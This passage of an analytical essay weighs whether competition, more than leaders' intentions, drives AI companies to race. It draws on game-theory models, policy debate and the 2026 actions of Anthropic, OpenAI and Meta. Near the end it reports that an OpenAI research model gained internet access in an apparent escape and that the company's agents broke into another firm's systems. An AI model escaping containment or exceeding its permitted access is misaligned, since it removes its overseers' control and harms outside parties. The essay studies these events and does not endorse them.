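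The result may still fit the maxim, because 10 shekels was a bargain when a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. But this explains the result after the fact, and it doesn't explain why parents were late less often when lateness cost them nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have kept every parent on time, much as Munger thought prison deterred price fixing better than modest fines did. The size of the penalty also matters for liability, Harris's preferred remedy. Meta's $17 billion settlement is about one month of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, which a company could treat as a price for carrying on. The required changes to Facebook and Instagram are harder to treat that way.

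### Whether the maxim can be tested

The day-care case leads to a more general objection, which is that the maxim can explain any outcome if any motive counts as an incentive. Wanting customers could explain why a company releases a model early, and wanting a reputation for safety could explain why it delays. Wanting a place in history could explain why a leader presses on while expecting disaster. No behaviour could then show the maxim to be wrong, so it doesn't rule out any outcome in advance.

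Harris's interviews are open to this objection because the prize he describes keeps changing. In 2023 it was an intimate place in users' lives. By November 2025 it was to "build a God, own the world economy and make trillions of dollars". He also passed on a friend's report that some people in the industry find it thrilling to start the fire. In April 2026, he called the arms race "the only story that matters" and used it to explain copyright disputes, teenage suicides, mass unemployment and military rivalry. Each explanation may be true, but a single cause used to explain so much needs an independent check, and Munger's warning about people who see one cause everywhere applies.

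The maxim becomes testable once someone names the reward, says who will respond to it and how, and sets a date, all before the result is known. Fear and ego can count as incentives too, provided the forecaster identifies them beforehand and doesn't infer them from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. In his forecast about intimacy, Harris named a reward and a kind of behaviour but gave no date or measure of success. His claim that in 2013 he foresaw the effects of social media is harder to check, because the long list of harms comes from later interviews, and the title of his presentation that year mentions only distraction and attention.

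Companion chatbots would make a good test of the maxim. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, while one that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind every extra message. The second company therefore has less reason to prolong a conversation, though it still wants customers to renew. The maxim predicts that advertising-funded chatbots will put more pressure on people who try to say goodbye than subscription chatbots will. Researchers could repeat De Freitas's count on both kinds of product after a fixed period. If they found no difference, the forecast would have failed, even if someone later proposed another motive to explain the result.

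## Whether competition overrides the intentions of AI company leaders

Harris's argument relies on his claims that incentives predict outcomes and that an AI company will race even if its leaders sincerely want to be careful, because holding back alone would only let a rival win. Whether the second claim is true depends on what each company stands to gain and lose.

### An illustration with two companies

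The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gains 3. If one races alone, it gains 4 and the careful one loses 1. If both race, each gains 1. A company that races also loses P, which covers damages, fines, lost customers and any other loss it expects to bear itself.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
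| **A is careful** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −1, B: 4 − P |
| **A races** | A: 4 − P, B: −1 | A: 1 − P, B: 1 − P |

When P is zero, a company gets more by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Harris describes, and it lasts as long as P is below 1. When P is between 1 and 2, the game is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by making the same choice it expects its rival to make. When P is above 2, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

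In a stag hunt, a company should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 2 − P. This threshold is 90 percent when P is 1.1 and 10 percent when P is 1.9. Liability, Harris's main remedy, raises P, so it can help well before P reaches 2 by reducing how much the companies need to trust each other.

P can also include good intentions. A chief executive who would hate to harm the public, and who actually controls the company, will count that harm as a loss. Intentions matter if they are strong enough to move P past 1 or 2. Incentive-caused bias can weaken their effect, because people who profit from racing tend to underestimate the harm it does.

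A catastrophe that hurts everybody affects incentives differently from a fine. Suppose both companies lose the same amount whenever either of them races. The careful company suffers along with the racer, so racing is still the better response to a rival that is certain to race, however large the loss. A shared loss can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it can't make care the best choice regardless of what the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when developers choose to deploy and reaches a bleaker result. The catastrophe falls on winner and loser alike, so it cancels out of their decisions and they race as if there were no risk. They stop only if each developer must itself bear the cost of ruin. Liability is hard to use for this, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe on that scale. The threat would have to come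 earlier, from compulsory insurance or penalties for smaller accidents.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

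In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that slightly reduces its safety level raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or the teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent.

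Halving the enmity, or how much each team minds another team succeeding, cuts the risk to 60 percent with five teams and to zero with two. Motives therefore matter a great deal in this model, but the only motive for caution it includes is the wish to avoid disaster, and the only motive that varies is enmity. The fear Harris reports among AI leaders, that a rival with worse values will succeed first, amounts to high enmity, and it can make well-meaning people reckless.

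*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Chicago researchers Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical number also matters for policy, because giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI but lowers the danger when there are fewer firms than that number and raises it when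 there are more.

One finding from this model counts against Harris's assumption that a company that holds back alone merely loses ground. If a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

In both models, the firms choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. The illustration has the same three ranges, but here the last exists even though the disaster is shared. The leading firm sets the danger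 for both, so it has its own reason to stop if a disaster is likely enough, and a rival that pauses can count on the leader to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, they put the risk at zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone's is public, because a front-runner that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But their teams move only once, whereas real companies can respond to cheating later, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency seems the better guide.

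### Whether AI is such a race

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In the 2022 AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she supposes that a player loses 1 by building AI, that a sole builder takes 10 from the other player, and that any building brings a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10 instead. A player who builds alone then expects to lose 1, while both players get zero if nobody builds. If the other player builds, the expected loss is 10 for sitting out and 6 for joining in. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player does better by building only if the other builds. In a more detailed model, Grace found a case where a player should put all its effort into safety even though its rival puts in none, because half of the safety work also protects the rival's AI.

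*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the dilemma ends. Racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of losing control of the AI exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more.

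Yet both run companies that are building AI as fast as they can, or were until recently. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest. She compares them to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. If she is right, some leaders are making a mistake, and better information could change their behavior without any new penalty. That would support Harris's campaign for public awareness, but it wouldn't fit the maxim very well.

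One reply to Grace is that a leader who believes the winner will control the world economy sets W very high, which raises the threshold. Another is that a stag hunt still ends in a race if everyone expects one. Grace accepts that holding back may make little sense against an opponent who is mistaken and racing anyway.

If expectations decide the matter, talk of a race can help create one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, objects on these grounds to the story that the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a co-author quotes him as calling it a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that China's government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy and has shown no sign of a vast state project to build AGI. They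 say American companies are racing one another and using China as an argument against regulation. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does cautiously mention exploring paths to general AI. Donald Trump also invoked the race when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

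The objection weakens Harris's claims about countries more than his claims about companies, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agree that the companies are racing. But Harris's own language carries some of the same risk, because each time he tells an audience that no company can stop alone, he gives executives another reason to expect the worst of their rivals. He thinks people have to see the race before they will demand rules for it, and he is probably right that this matters more than the risk, since executives mostly know already what their competitors are doing.

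In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that markets can reward safety. They treat AI much like earlier technologies and expect it to change society over decades. They think safety works differently in different industries, and Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay mentions aviation and self-driving cars. The car industry helps their case. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

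But a regulator did part of that work, and everybody could see whose car had hit the pedestrian. Markets punish harm to customers much more reliably than harm to outsiders. If criminals use a chatbot to design a virus, most of the victims won't be the developer's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that AI companies neglect research into unlikely catastrophes. Harris's argument is therefore much stronger for rare, widespread harms than for everyday reliability.

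### What the companies did

In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026), published in September, technology policy writer Paul Barrett objects that executives who blame the race present themselves as "passive witnesses" to a danger that somebody else should prevent. He says that if Amodei thinks AI companies must slow down, he should slow down his own. The Chicago researchers are more charitable. In their model, a firm may sincerely want industry-wide rules because slowing down alone would hurt it too much. Both readings fit the same speeches, so the companies' actions are better evidence.

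Anthropic gave up government business over its terms of use. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Intention explains Anthropic's refusal better than incentive. The company may have hoped to please customers and staff, but it kept to its terms after the consequences were clear, when giving way would have been easier. Competition still limited what the refusal achieved, because OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon and the military still had a supplier.

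Anthropic's safety commitments are better evidence for Harris. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and kept only a narrower commitment to delay. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were advancing rapidly. Kaplan may have been making a convenient excuse, but Harris would have predicted his explanation. Anthropic could have dropped the promise without anyone there caring less about safety.

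Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was roughly what Barrett had asked for in September.

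The effect may be tiny. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the response of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rest on guesses about how much AI speeds up research, but even delays several times longer would fall well short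 of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic probably delayed because its leaders wanted to, and kept the delay short because of competition. The company took a pause it could manage and asked for a law to impose a longer one on everybody. But the incentives had also been shifting. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to help develop the means to slow AI development. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55 and 77 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why people bought, but it doesn't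 support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A changed incentive explains the timing better than intention does. OpenAI's leaders had said for years that they cared about safety, and in July the company's agents had already broken into another company's systems. A second escape made further breaches, and the lawsuits that might follow, look more likely. But the incident also gave the leaders new information, and a leader who cared only about safety would have stopped too, to find out what had gone wrong, so this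 case can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

Meta's settlement with the states is a clearer case, because legal liability changed a product that good intentions had not. Rosenstein says that he and his colleagues had been warning about the harm from such platforms since his early days at Facebook, and that the "like" button became a central piece of evidence in the trial. Facebook and Instagram kept showing minors their "like" counts despite those warnings, but Meta agreed to stop once it was on trial. In the terms of the illustration, the payment alone, about a month's revenue, may have left P below 1, but the promised product changes bind Meta whatever the size of P. They don't bind its competitors, and one that still shows teenagers their "like" counts may win some of their time.
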